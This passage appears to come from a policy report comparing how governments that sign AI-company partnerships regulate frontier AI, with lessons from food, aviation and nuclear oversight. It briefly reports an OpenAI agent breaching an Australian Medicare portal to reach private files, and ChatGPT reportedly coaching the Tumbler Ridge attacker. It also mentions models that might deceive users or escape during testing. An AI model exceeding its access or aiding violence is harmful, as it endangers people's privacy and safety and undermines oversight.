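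The most plausible risk of a law is that companies would cooperate only as much as it requires. A company that now gives AISI unfinished models with the safety filters off might, under a legal duty, send only a finished model with its filters on, through its lawyers, and offer no further help. A statute could list the help that testers need, but Parliament would have to guess what future tests will involve.

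AISI's work since October gives limited evidence that regulating would not cost a government its access to models. The government tabled its cyber bill clause on 19 October. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports tests of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which requires the company's help. OpenAI therefore did not end this kind of cooperation in response to the clause. But the bill had not become law, and AISI did not state whether it had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before the public did.

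Cooperation also grew in the United States when mandatory tests seemed possible. In spring 2026 the White House was considering requiring tests of frontier models before release, which Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared to the approval of new drugs. On 5 May the Commerce Department's testing centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, building on earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AI Central. The companies may have hoped to show that mandatory tests were unnecessary, as critics of voluntary commitments would expect. If so, the prospect of a law gave testers more access, and a government that ruled out legislation to protect its access would remove one of the companies' reasons to grant it.

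## Whether countries with partnerships regulate less

If partnerships soften oversight, governments that sign with AI companies should afterwards drop, weaken or delay rules more often than governments that do not. The British case alone cannot settle this, because nobody knows what ministers would have done about the frontier bill without the memoranda. The table compares six other governments that signed agreements with AI companies against the European Union, which signed none.

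| Government | Agreements with AI companies | AI-specific duties before signing | What happened afterwards | Enforcement against developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Anthropic and Microsoft, April 2026 | None, after the government gave up its plan for them in December 2025 | Promise of binding standards in July 2026 and a regulator in November | None, as there is no law yet |
| Canada | Cohere, August 2025 | None, after a bill lapsed in January 2025 | Bill on chatbots and social media, June 2026 | None under an AI law |
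| Japan | OpenAI and Anthropic, October 2025 | Law of May 2025, with no penalties | Continued reliance on voluntary guidance | No fines available |
| South Korea | OpenAI, October 2025 | Act passed in December 2024 | Act in force from January 2026 | No fines before January 2027 |
| Estonia | OpenAI, February 2025 | EU AI Act | Same as the EU | Left to the European Commission |
| Greece | OpenAI, September 2025 | EU AI Act | Same as the EU | Left to the European Commission |
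| European Union | None | AI Act, in force since August 2024 | High-risk duties postponed in July 2026 | Commission powers since August 2026, no fines yet |

The agreements differ. Estonia's is mainly about schools, and Canada's is with a Canadian company that ministers hope will compete with American companies. All seven countries also have privacy, consumer and criminal laws that apply to AI developers, so a blank in the third column does not mean that developers were unregulated.

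### Australia

Australia has changed its position on AI regulation twice. In September 2024 Ed Husic, then the industry minister, proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and published a voluntary standard to use in the meantime. There was already reason to doubt that a voluntary standard would be enough. TechRepublic's *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI* cites an index in which 78% of Australian businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but were right in only 29% of cases.

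Tim Ayres replaced Husic after the May 2025 election. That August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, urged ministers to stop work on the guardrails and to treat AI-specific rules as a last resort. It estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. Startup Daily (2025) reported that the government was already moving away from Husic's plans, and quoted Ayres as saying ministers would "take our time to work through" the questions.

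The National AI Plan of December 2025 made it official that Australia would have no AI Act and no mandatory guardrails. *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, a commentary by the law firm MinterEllison, interprets this as a choice to speed up investment and innovation. The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe* gives a different reason, that existing laws mostly apply to any technology and regulators already know their own fields. The government also promised not to hesitate if more regulation proved necessary. Business groups and the Productivity Commission welcomed the plan, while several experts complained that it lacked a clear means of enforcement, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

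Ministers dropped the guardrails four months before Ayres signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April 2026, but the government's contact with the company began earlier. The Australian Government's *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), a set of officials' briefing papers released under freedom of information law, records that Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, met Anthropic in the United States on 11 August 2025, while the government was reconsidering the guardrails. It also records that ministers announced their intention to negotiate with leading AI companies in the same December plan that dropped the guardrails. The briefing does not link the meeting to the decision on guardrails, although officials blacked out parts of it before release. The Productivity Commission's advice and the change of minister are enough to explain the decision. A general wish for investment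 is also enough, and would explain the memorandum too.

In the briefing, under the heading "What we want", officials listed Anthropic's investment and operations in Australia first and managing AI's effects on society last. Announcing the agreement, Ayres said it showed Australia was "open for business". Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told the news agency AAP that making one company's models safe was not enough, and that Australia should put real money into AI rather than rely on a non-binding agreement (AAP's *AI giant Anthropic signs safety pact with Australia*).

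In their memorandum, which the Australian Government (2026) published in full, Australia and Anthropic agreed that it gives the company no preferential treatment in procurement, grants "or regulatory decisions". The British memoranda have no similar wording on regulatory decisions. A similar Australian agreement with Microsoft followed on 23 April. The clause is worth copying, though it only addresses favouritism towards one company and would not prevent a government from being lenient with all of them.

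The papers also show that in March 2026, while the government was preparing its expectations for data centres, officials discussed with Anthropic how to recognise them in the memorandum. One expectation was that data centres pay for their own power supply. An official proposed thanking the company for its earlier engagement on the subject. Anthropic then promised to align its Australian operations with the expectations. The company therefore had a say on the government's draft, which critics could object to. But in July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that he would turn the expectations into legal obligations, so in this case the voluntary promise did not replace a law.

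Lawyers and academics disagreed about the significance of the July announcement. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) called it a reversal of the move away from regulation. Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian centre that studies automated decision-making, thought the government was still avoiding hard regulation and relying on softer standards, much as other countries were. The disagreement is mostly about what the rules cover. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised legal duties on energy and water for large data centres, with legislation early in 2027, and said that no company should train on Australian creative works without the artist's control, but they left safety for later. This was a modest burden for a company that builds models and rents computing space.

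Albanese reached the opposite conclusion from Reynolds, which bears on the argument about dependence. In the speech that launched the standards, published by his office as *AI in Australia's interests*, he said he was serious about attracting frontier investment. He then argued that AI companies need land and energy, which Australia has, and "that means we can set the terms". Britain has less land and more expensive electricity, so a British minister could not simply make the same argument. But Albanese's example shows that a government can want the companies' money and still conclude that it should regulate before they have built anything.

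The stricter rules came after an accident on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into a government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and reached private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and promised to help governments and developers work out how to disclose such incidents.

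On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator. It would enforce standards on every frontier company seeking to operate in Australia, including the government's partners Anthropic and Microsoft, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Companies would have to control security throughout a model's development, manage serious risks, and quickly report incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Ministers also accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm.

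The EU and South Korea already have AI laws, so Albanese's description of Australia as a "first mover" is generous. His government has not yet set the penalties or introduced a bill. Australia's AI Safety Institute would do the independent checks, but it is part of the industry department, which negotiated the Anthropic memorandum and is trying to attract AI companies.

Australia is some evidence against the view that signing leads to softer rules, because seven months after its first memorandum it was planning tougher measures than any it had considered before. That evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because OpenAI, whose agent intruded into the government's health system, was not a federal partner under the memoranda. OpenAI's agreement of December 2025 was with NEXTDC, a data centre operator, for a A$7 billion site in Sydney whose jobs the government publicly welcomed, according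 to Dawn's *ChatGPT maker strikes deal on $4.6bn AI centre in Australia* (2025). The state of South Australia did sign with OpenAI, as Godde reported in *South Australian Premier Peter Malinauskas pens deal with ChatGPT developer*, but a state does not write national AI law. Almost any government would also react to an intrusion into its own health system. It is unclear whether ministers would have moved as fast if the agent had been Anthropic's and the victim a private firm.

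### Canada

Canada proposed AI regulation before it had a partnership with an AI company. Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022. It would have put duties on the makers of "high-impact" systems, with fines for breaking them. Critics, including many who wanted stricter rules, complained that it left nearly everything important to later regulations. The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed every government bill that had not passed. The prorogation explains the bill's failure without any need to assume regulatory capture.

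The next government's decision not to revive it is more interesting. Evan Solomon, whom Mark Carney appointed as Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said that June that Canada would move away from dwelling on warnings and regulation, and that the United States and China did not want to accept constraints. In August he signed an agreement with Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses, to explore using its products in the public service and selling them abroad. Here too the policy changed before the agreement was signed. But the government already had a financial interest in Cohere before the policy changed, having committed C$240 million in December 2024 to help the company pay for computing power.

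Ministers have more reason to protect a domestic company that they have funded than a foreign one that has promised to explore some pilot projects. If Cohere fails, Canada loses the money and a sovereign digital alternative of the kind that Solomon presented as a need in an interview with the news site BetaKit (Nichols (2026), in *Minister Evan Solomon on why Ottawa wants Canadians to adopt AI*). There is no record of Cohere asking the government not to revive the old bill, and it would have had little need to.

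In Canada, by contrast, the government put pressure on OpenAI after a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. When it emerged that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police, Solomon summoned the company's safety staff to Ottawa to explain. In June the government published an AI strategy and introduced a privacy bill and an online safety bill (Karadeglija 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*).

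Canada's online safety bill, C-34, would bar under-16s from social media and regulate chatbots. Stan (2026), in *Canada's social media ban also takes aim at AI chatbots*, thought enforcement would be the difficult part. The bill would require companies to act "responsibly", reduce the risk of harmful content and have procedures for users in crisis, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of a Canadian group that campaigns on AI safety, called the bill an important first step whose effect would depend on the details.

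The bill is narrower than the one that lapsed. A law about chatbots affects OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of individual users, much more directly than Cohere, which sells mainly to organisations. One would expect this if the government were sparing Cohere, its partner, but also if it were responding to a killing in which a chatbot was involved. The second explanation doesn't require a hidden motive.

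In late September, after reports that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge attacker, Carney said Parliament would deal with AI safety in the autumn. Karadeglija could not tell whether he meant C-34 or something new (*Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). On frontier AI, Solomon spoke of "advocating alongside our partners" abroad (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). By November he was calling Canadians' safety the government's "number one priority" (Jäger, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*, 2026). The government's tone had changed a good deal since June 2025, but Canada still had no law on frontier developers.

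### Japan and South Korea

Japan settled on a light law before its government signed anything with an American developer. In February 2024, a project team in the governing Liberal Democratic Party drafted a stricter version, with safety duties for developers of the most powerful models and penalties for ignoring them. The law that passed in May 2025 has neither, and mainly promotes AI research and use. Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures, and ministers can investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice, but they cannot fine anyone for ignoring it.

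The government explained that Japan had fallen behind in developing and using AI, that the public remained anxious about it, and that existing laws could deal with most crimes and harms. The Digital Agency, which modernises public services, announced its cooperation with OpenAI that October, and Anthropic signed a memorandum with Japan's AI safety institute the same month. In July 2026, the researchers at ADM+S still described Japan as relying on voluntary guidance.

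Japan's mild AI law came before the agreements, so they cannot have caused it. Japan had also favoured guidelines over binding AI rules for years before OpenAI opened its Tokyo office in April 2024, which weakens the argument that the company's relationship with Japan influenced the law. The office did open between the party's strict draft and the mild law, but the draft was an exception to Japan's usual approach and never became government policy.

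South Korea's AI law took effect on schedule after the government signed a memorandum with OpenAI, which is harder for critics of these partnerships to explain. The National Assembly passed the law in December 2024, the government signed the memorandum on 1 October 2025, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and take extra care with systems that affect matters such as health, loans and hiring. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing must identify and reduce risks. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in Korea.

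South Korea softened the law's enforcement but kept its duties. The science ministry, which also signed the OpenAI memorandum, decided not to impose fines for at least a year after the law took effect. The timing and the size of the fines give little reason to attribute this to the partnership. The ministry was already planning a grace period in September 2025, before it signed the memorandum, and said companies needed time to prepare. The loudest complaints came from Korean startups. The largest fine under the law is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is negligible for OpenAI, so a company that wanted to escape the law would have had more reason to fight the duties.

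Industry had influence over Korean policy that didn't depend on a memorandum. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, used to run the AI research arm of LG, the electronics group. The government was also paying for Korean companies to build their own models. As in Canada, pressure is more likely to come from the domestic companies that ministers want to succeed than from the foreign companies they sign memoranda with.

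### Estonia, Greece and the EU

Estonia and Greece both signed agreements with OpenAI when the EU's AI Act was already law, and neither government could repeal it. Estonia agreed in February 2025 to bring a version of ChatGPT into its secondary schools from that autumn. Greece signed an agreement covering schools and startups in September 2025, a month after the Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply. Only the European Commission can enforce those duties, so an Estonian minister who wanted to do OpenAI a favour could only have lobbied in Brussels.

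In these cases, the state that signs the deal is separate from the body that polices the developer. This is their best argument that partnership and regulation can coexist, and it rests more on institutions than on governments' virtue. National authorities still supervise many of the people and companies that use AI in sensitive areas under the AI Act. If either government were inclined to be lenient, it would most likely show in its supervision of AI in schools, where it is both a customer and a regulator. It is too early to judge, since most of those duties have not started.

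The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment, credit and policing, which were originally due to begin in August 2026. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the deadline. The duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for those systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and machinery.

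The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. It also wanted to make European industry more competitive. European manufacturers had lobbied hard for a pause, and the American government disliked the whole law. The EU had no memorandum with any AI company, which shows that a government can back away from regulation without a partnership.

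The EU is an imperfect control, however. The day before the Commission's proposal, the leaders of France and Germany, the EU's two largest members, called for a one-year delay to the high-risk duties at a summit in Berlin. At the same summit, their governments announced a partnership with the French developer Mistral and the German software company SAP to bring AI into public administration. But both governments had already resisted strict rules on general-purpose models in 2023, when French officials were openly worried about the effect on Mistral.

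The amendment also did not change the frontier developers' duties or the Commission's power to enforce them, and it added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people. The EU mostly postponed duties on companies that build AI into recruitment software or machinery, many of them European. If lobbying explains the delay, the successful lobbying did not come mainly from the companies that sign memoranda with governments.

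### What so few cases can establish

None of the four governments outside the EU signed a partnership and then abandoned a rule it had been planning. Before signing, Australia had dropped its guardrails, Canada's bill had lapsed, Japan had passed its mild law and South Korea was planning its grace period. This is reasonable evidence against the critics' simplest claim, that signing a memorandum leads governments to weaken regulation. It is only weak evidence against the subtler claim that contact with companies and hopes of investment have this effect, because those usually begin long before anyone signs. Charlton's meeting with Anthropic in August 2025 and Canada's funding for Cohere are examples.

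Counting how many governments weakened their rules can't show whether partnerships were the cause, because there are too few governments to compare. Even if all six governments with partnerships had weakened their rules and only the EU, which has none, had not, the pattern could easily be a coincidence. If partnerships had no effect, the chance that the one exception among the seven would be the government without a partnership is one in seven, or about 14%. Estonia and Greece are subject to EU law, which leaves five separate legal systems and raises the chance to one in five. The actual pattern is far from perfect, since the EU postponed duties without a partnership and South Korea brought a law into force with one.

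The EU has no partnership and has the strictest law of the seven, but it differs from the others in ways that make the comparison less informative. It has a much larger market, a civil service that specializes in writing rules, and a law that it agreed before most of these partnerships existed. Any of these might explain both its strictness and its lack of interest in a memorandum.

The other governments are also all rich democracies allied with the United States. They faced the same change in political mood in 2025, when the Trump administration attacked foreign technology rules and their ministers began to talk about growth. Ministers in Canberra, Ottawa, Tokyo and Seoul gave much the same reasons for restraint, and so did the Commission. Because governments with and without partnerships gave these reasons in the same year, the partnerships probably weren't the source of those reasons.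 The company lobbying behind that shared mood could still count as capture, but comparing signatories with non-signatories can't detect influence that affects both groups.

Policy changed in 2026 in response to harm that voters could understand. Australia acted after a breach of a Medicare portal, and Canada's ministers hardened their language after a school shooting. Partnerships didn't prevent either response. But neither government had acted on earlier warnings, and Husic had proposed guardrails two years before the Medicare breach.

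A sharper test would be to compare how officials in one country treat partners and other companies under the same rule. Australia may allow this comparison if Parliament creates the new regulator, because Anthropic and Microsoft have memoranda with the federal government and other developers may not. South Korea will allow it after January 2027, when its ministry can start fining companies, including the one it signed an agreement with.

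## How to cooperate with an industry and still regulate it

Governments worked closely with food manufacturers, aircraft makers and nuclear engineers for decades before they signed agreements with AI companies. Those earlier arrangements have had time to succeed or fail, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Salt in English food

*Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* describes how Britain's Food Standards Agency, which operated at arm's length from ministers, set out in 2003 to cut average salt intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 grams by 2010. After consulting the industry, the agency published salt targets in 2006 for 85 types of food. It tracked the salt in products through a databank and measured people's intake from urine collected over 24 hours. Between 2004 and 2011 the salt in breakfast cereals fell by 57% and in sweet biscuits by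 25%. Average intake fell steadily but was still about 8 grams in 2011, well above the 6-gram goal.

The agency could not fine a baker for missing a target, so its programme depended on cooperation as much as any memorandum with an AI company does. But a public body wrote the targets and checked the results.

In 2011 a new government introduced the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies signed pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work, and reported their own progress. *Comparative institutional analysis for public health* quotes the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, arguing that partnership could secure "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation".

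*Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake* (Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a change with the trend after it. Men's average salt intake fell by 0.20 grams a day each year from 2003 to 2010, but by only 0.11 after 2011. For women, the annual fall shrank from 0.12 grams to 0.07. After seven years at the slower rate, men would be eating about 0.6 grams a day more than if the old trend had continued. Using a simulation of the population's health, Laverty and colleagues attributed about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer between 2011 and 2018 to the change.

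The estimate assumes that the old trend could have continued. Manufacturers probably made the easiest cuts first, so some slowdown was likely under any policy. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought progress had stalled partly because many consumers find unsalted food unpalatable, and doubted that salt causes much stomach cancer. The slowdown is well measured, but how much of it the Deal caused is less certain, and the cancer figure is the weakest part of the estimate.

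The company pledges are another reason to think the Deal added little. In *Has a public–private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) reviewed companies' food pledges and progress reports. According to the trade publication Just Food, they concluded that most of the actions seemed clearly or possibly under way already. The progress reports were so sparse and inconsistent that the researchers could hardly tell what companies had done. Susan Jebb, the Oxford professor who chaired the Deal's food network, welcomed the evaluation and remained optimistic about the Deal's potential.

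Partnerships of this kind don't always fail. In *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*, Blanchard, Bridge and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 studies of seven partnerships in four countries. Six studies of salt in products had mixed results. Five others examined the partnerships' documents and found narrow aims, uneven participation and poor monitoring.

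AI companies' published safety policies look more like the Responsibility Deal than the programme before it, because each company chooses its own thresholds and reports on its own progress. AISI does the sort of measuring the Food Standards Agency did, but no public body has set targets to compare its results with.

### Boeing's own inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees do some of the work of certifying that a design is safe, because the manufacturers have far more engineers than the government. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees belonged to the unit that did this work, and the FAA office overseeing them had about 45 staff.

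The new aircraft had software that could push its nose down because of a single faulty sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In September 2020, the transport committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

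The FAA could have kept the Boeing 737 MAX out of service by refusing to certify it. The FAA's oversight failed because the people who understood the software worked for Boeing, which controlled their careers. In December 2020, Congress responded by giving the agency a say in which of a manufacturer's employees may act on its behalf and by protecting those employees' right to talk to the agency directly.

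AISI employs its own experts and runs its own tests, so it relies on developers' staff much less than the FAA relied on Boeing's. But unlike the FAA, it cannot refuse a certificate.

Boeing's case also bears on one of Burnham's four principles for AI. In the transcript that Byrne published, the prime minister suggested that the independent experts who check developers might be "embedded within the AI labs". Whether that resembles Boeing's arrangement depends on who employs them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps inspectors permanently at the sites it regulates, with at least two at each nuclear power plant. But it pays them itself and normally moves them within seven years so that they don't become too attached to the people they inspect.

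### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and license reactors. In 1961 it tried to manage the conflict by giving its regulatory staff a separate director, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both sides. By the early 1970s critics, including some of the commission's own scientists, doubted that reactors' emergency cooling systems would work in an accident, and long public hearings made the dispute public. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving safety and licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to another agency.

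After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator despite the split. Many of the regulator's staff had come from the old body and brought their habits with them.

Britain's arrangement for AI is closer to America's arrangement for nuclear power in 1961 than to the one in 1974. AISI has its own directors, but it shares an office with a taskforce that promotes growth, and both answer to the prime minister. The conflict is probably milder than in the American case, because the Atomic Energy Commission had spent years developing the technology it then had to judge. A speaker in a Lords debate on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026) also compared the two technologies, noting that private companies lead in AI, whereas government laboratories led in early nuclear power.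 The speaker thought this partly explained governments' "squeamishness" about regulating AI. Because ministries did not invent frontier models, they have less pride at stake but also know less about them.

### When self-policing works

The best statistical evidence on whether companies keep their promises comes from American air pollution regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which companies that committed to self-policing went on to improve.

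Companies were more likely to follow through on a commitment to regulate themselves if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment. Companies with a bad record were also less likely to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

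Close inspection helps and explicit threats hurt, possibly because a company that signs a promise to escape punishment has what it wanted as soon as it signs, whereas inspections continue afterwards. The finding comes from comparing companies that regulators had chosen to treat differently, so differences between the companies themselves may explain part of it.

British ministers met one of these conditions by signing memoranda with AI companies without threatening them. They have not met the other, because nobody routinely inspects the developers. Short and Toffel's results also suggest that if ministers rushed out a bill and offered to drop it in return for better pledges, the pledges would probably achieve little.

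### What carries over to AI

Cooperation worked best in these industries when a public body set the standard, gathered its own evidence and kept monitoring companies after they made promises. The Boeing and nuclear cases also show that the people who judge safety should not depend on the company or on a superior whose job is to help the industry grow.

Some of this is harder with AI. Anyone can buy a biscuit and measure its salt, but a tester needs the developer's help to examine an unreleased model with its filters off. Scientists have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Investigators can usually work out why an aircraft crashed, but a model that helps a fraudster may leave no trace. A developer can also release its model in Britain last, whereas a nuclear plant cannot move abroad.

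The FAA and the Atomic Energy Commission regulated companies that the US government wanted to succeed as national champions. Most frontier AI developers are American, so a British regulator has less reason to protect them, although ministers may want their investment.

### The ten gaps in Britain's defences

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the most complete set of British proposals in its November 2026 report. It wants a regulator separate from AISI and a legal right for the government to access models. It organised its recommendations around ten gaps. The table sets each one against the four channels of capture that critics describe: hoped-for investment, information that companies control, people and status, and promises in place of law.

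| Gap | What closing it would change | Channel it narrows |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm | Companies would stop choosing their own thresholds | Promises |
| Legal access to models | Testers could insist on seeing a model | Information |
| Independent verification | Outsiders would check companies' safety claims | Information |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Duties would begin before a model is on sale | Promises |
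| Safety evidence before release | Developers would have to make a case for release | Information |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Officials would hear of failures by right | Information |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Test results could have consequences | Promises |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Developers would take more care before publishing weights | Promises |
| Liability and redress | Injured people could act without waiting for ministers | Investment |
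| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff could safely contradict their employer | Information |

Nine of the ten gaps concern information or promises. Only liability concerns the hope of investment, since a court hearing a claim for damages is not trying to attract data centres. None concerns the careers of officials and ministers. Even if Parliament closed every gap, it would need other measures to deal with those two channels.

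The committee thought no single approach would be enough, so it proposed targeted laws for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. A general duty would stay relevant longer than detailed rules because it doesn't name particular tests. But a regulator would have to decide what the duty requires, so the companies' advice on that question would matter a great deal.

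The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's hearings showed how Parliament can avoid relying on one source of information. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. They put that evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned AISI and senior officials. Private meetings between a minister and a company have no equivalent process.

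### A legal right to examine models

A right of access to models would mainly remove the influence companies gain by controlling information, because a company could no longer decide which models AISI sees or reward it for a lenient report.

The main drawback is delay. Suppose a new model would earn its developer £1 million a day in Britain and AISI needed three weeks to test it. If the developer could not release the model until testing ended, it would lose up to £21 million, and its customers would wait too. Testing the model while the developer is already using it internally would reduce the delay, because much of the work could happen before the planned release date.

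*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. Reynolds objects to compulsory testing, and officials fear that it would lead AISI to lose the early access it now gets voluntarily. Companies would be most likely to do only what the law required if compulsory testing replaced the voluntary arrangement.

Parliament could keep the voluntary arrangement and allow AISI or a regulator to use the legal power only when a company refuses or withholds something important. That follows Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to begin with persuasion. It also fits Short and Toffel's findings, if ministers use the power as part of routine oversight and don't threaten companies with it to extract pledges. A company that already shares its models voluntarily would notice little change.

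### Independent verification

AISI is small, and several developers now release models every month, so other organisations will have to do some of the checking. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could help set requirements for private assurance firms, which would test AI systems for government and business. The UK Accreditation Service, which certifies testing laboratories, could then approve firms that met those requirements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite an official estimate that the British assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The committee hopes Britain will export assurance services.

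Third-party audits would make regulators less dependent on companies for information only if the auditors were independent of those companies. Usually, a company picks and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied with the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

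The experiment is unusually strong evidence because it assigned factories to the new system at random. But measuring smoke from a chimney is simpler than judging whether a model might deceive its users, and easier for a second tester to check. Few firms can test frontier models, and many of their staff have worked for the developers. Assigning testers at random would do little good if there were only two firms to choose from.

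Developers would object to giving outsiders access to unreleased models, because thieves or rivals might get hold of them. Assurance firms might object too, because a central fund would stop them from competing for well-paying clients. A government that promotes assurance as a growing export industry may also hesitate to stop these firms from choosing their clients.

### A statute for AISI and a separate regulator

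The committee describes AISI as "not a regulator", and there is a good case for keeping it that way. British aviation already separates investigation from enforcement. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed, and the Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces the rules. Investigators don't assign blame, and the law restricts the release of cockpit recordings, so crews have less reason to hide their mistakes. Although the branch belongs to the transport department, it can also compel people to give evidence.

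The same division would answer part of the officials' fear about AISI's access, because companies could share sensitive material with testers who cannot fine them. But Parliament would have to decide what the testers must pass on. If they could tell the regulator nothing, Britain's regulator would still have the power to act without the information AISI holds. A workable rule might protect what engineers say in confidence while requiring AISI to report any serious danger it finds.

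A statute could also protect AISI from ministers, which matters for the investment channel. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's economic forecasts, already has such protection. The law requires it to publish its forecasts, and the Treasury cannot appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of a committee of MPs. The office has no power over the budget, but a chancellor can't quietly suppress an unwelcome forecast. A similar law for AISI could require it to publish its findings, with exceptions for dangerous details. Kyle promised in 2024 to put the institute at arm's length, but ministers would now have to give up control of a body that the prime minister has only just brought into his own office.

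Two committees disagree about how much a new regulator should cover. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says that no single body coordinates AI regulation, and that powerful developers pass liability to the smaller organisations that use their systems. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the committee wants a new oversight body to regulate the entire supply chain. That would cover biased hiring software as well as frontier models. The business committee focused on frontier safety. Breese describes legislators as torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm that AI is already doing.

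A regulator with the wider remit would be harder to capture, since it would deal with hundreds of firms and no single developer would dominate its work. It would also need many more specialists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset, and a new regulator would compete for the same people. The FAA's experience with Boeing shows the danger of giving a regulator powers but too few people who understand the product. Parliament could save some money by giving powers over frontier AI to an existing regulator such as Ofcom, but it would still have to pay for the experts.

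Narayan gave the government's objection in April 2026, in reply to a parliamentary question about requiring independent assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive abilities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He repeated the government's position that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, and said that AISI's role was to build the evidence. That answer is reasonable for a system that sorts job applications, but it doesn't fit a model whose offensive abilities may cause harm before anyone deploys it in a regulated service, or one that escapes while its developer is testing it.

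### Publishing the agreements

The government already publishes its memoranda on services and investment, but not the terms on which companies let AISI test their models. In 2024 the Lords communications committee asked for stronger transparency at AISI to guard against capture, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary, *large language models and generative ai house of lords report*. Publishing the testing terms would let outsiders see whether a company can delay or veto a report. It would also let MPs compare what a company promised with what it did.

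The Responsibility Deal is a cautionary example because its pledges were public, but companies' progress reports followed no common format. A useful register would list every frontier model released in Britain, the date AISI received it, how long the tests lasted and whether AISI saw the final version. It would also record any refusal by the company.

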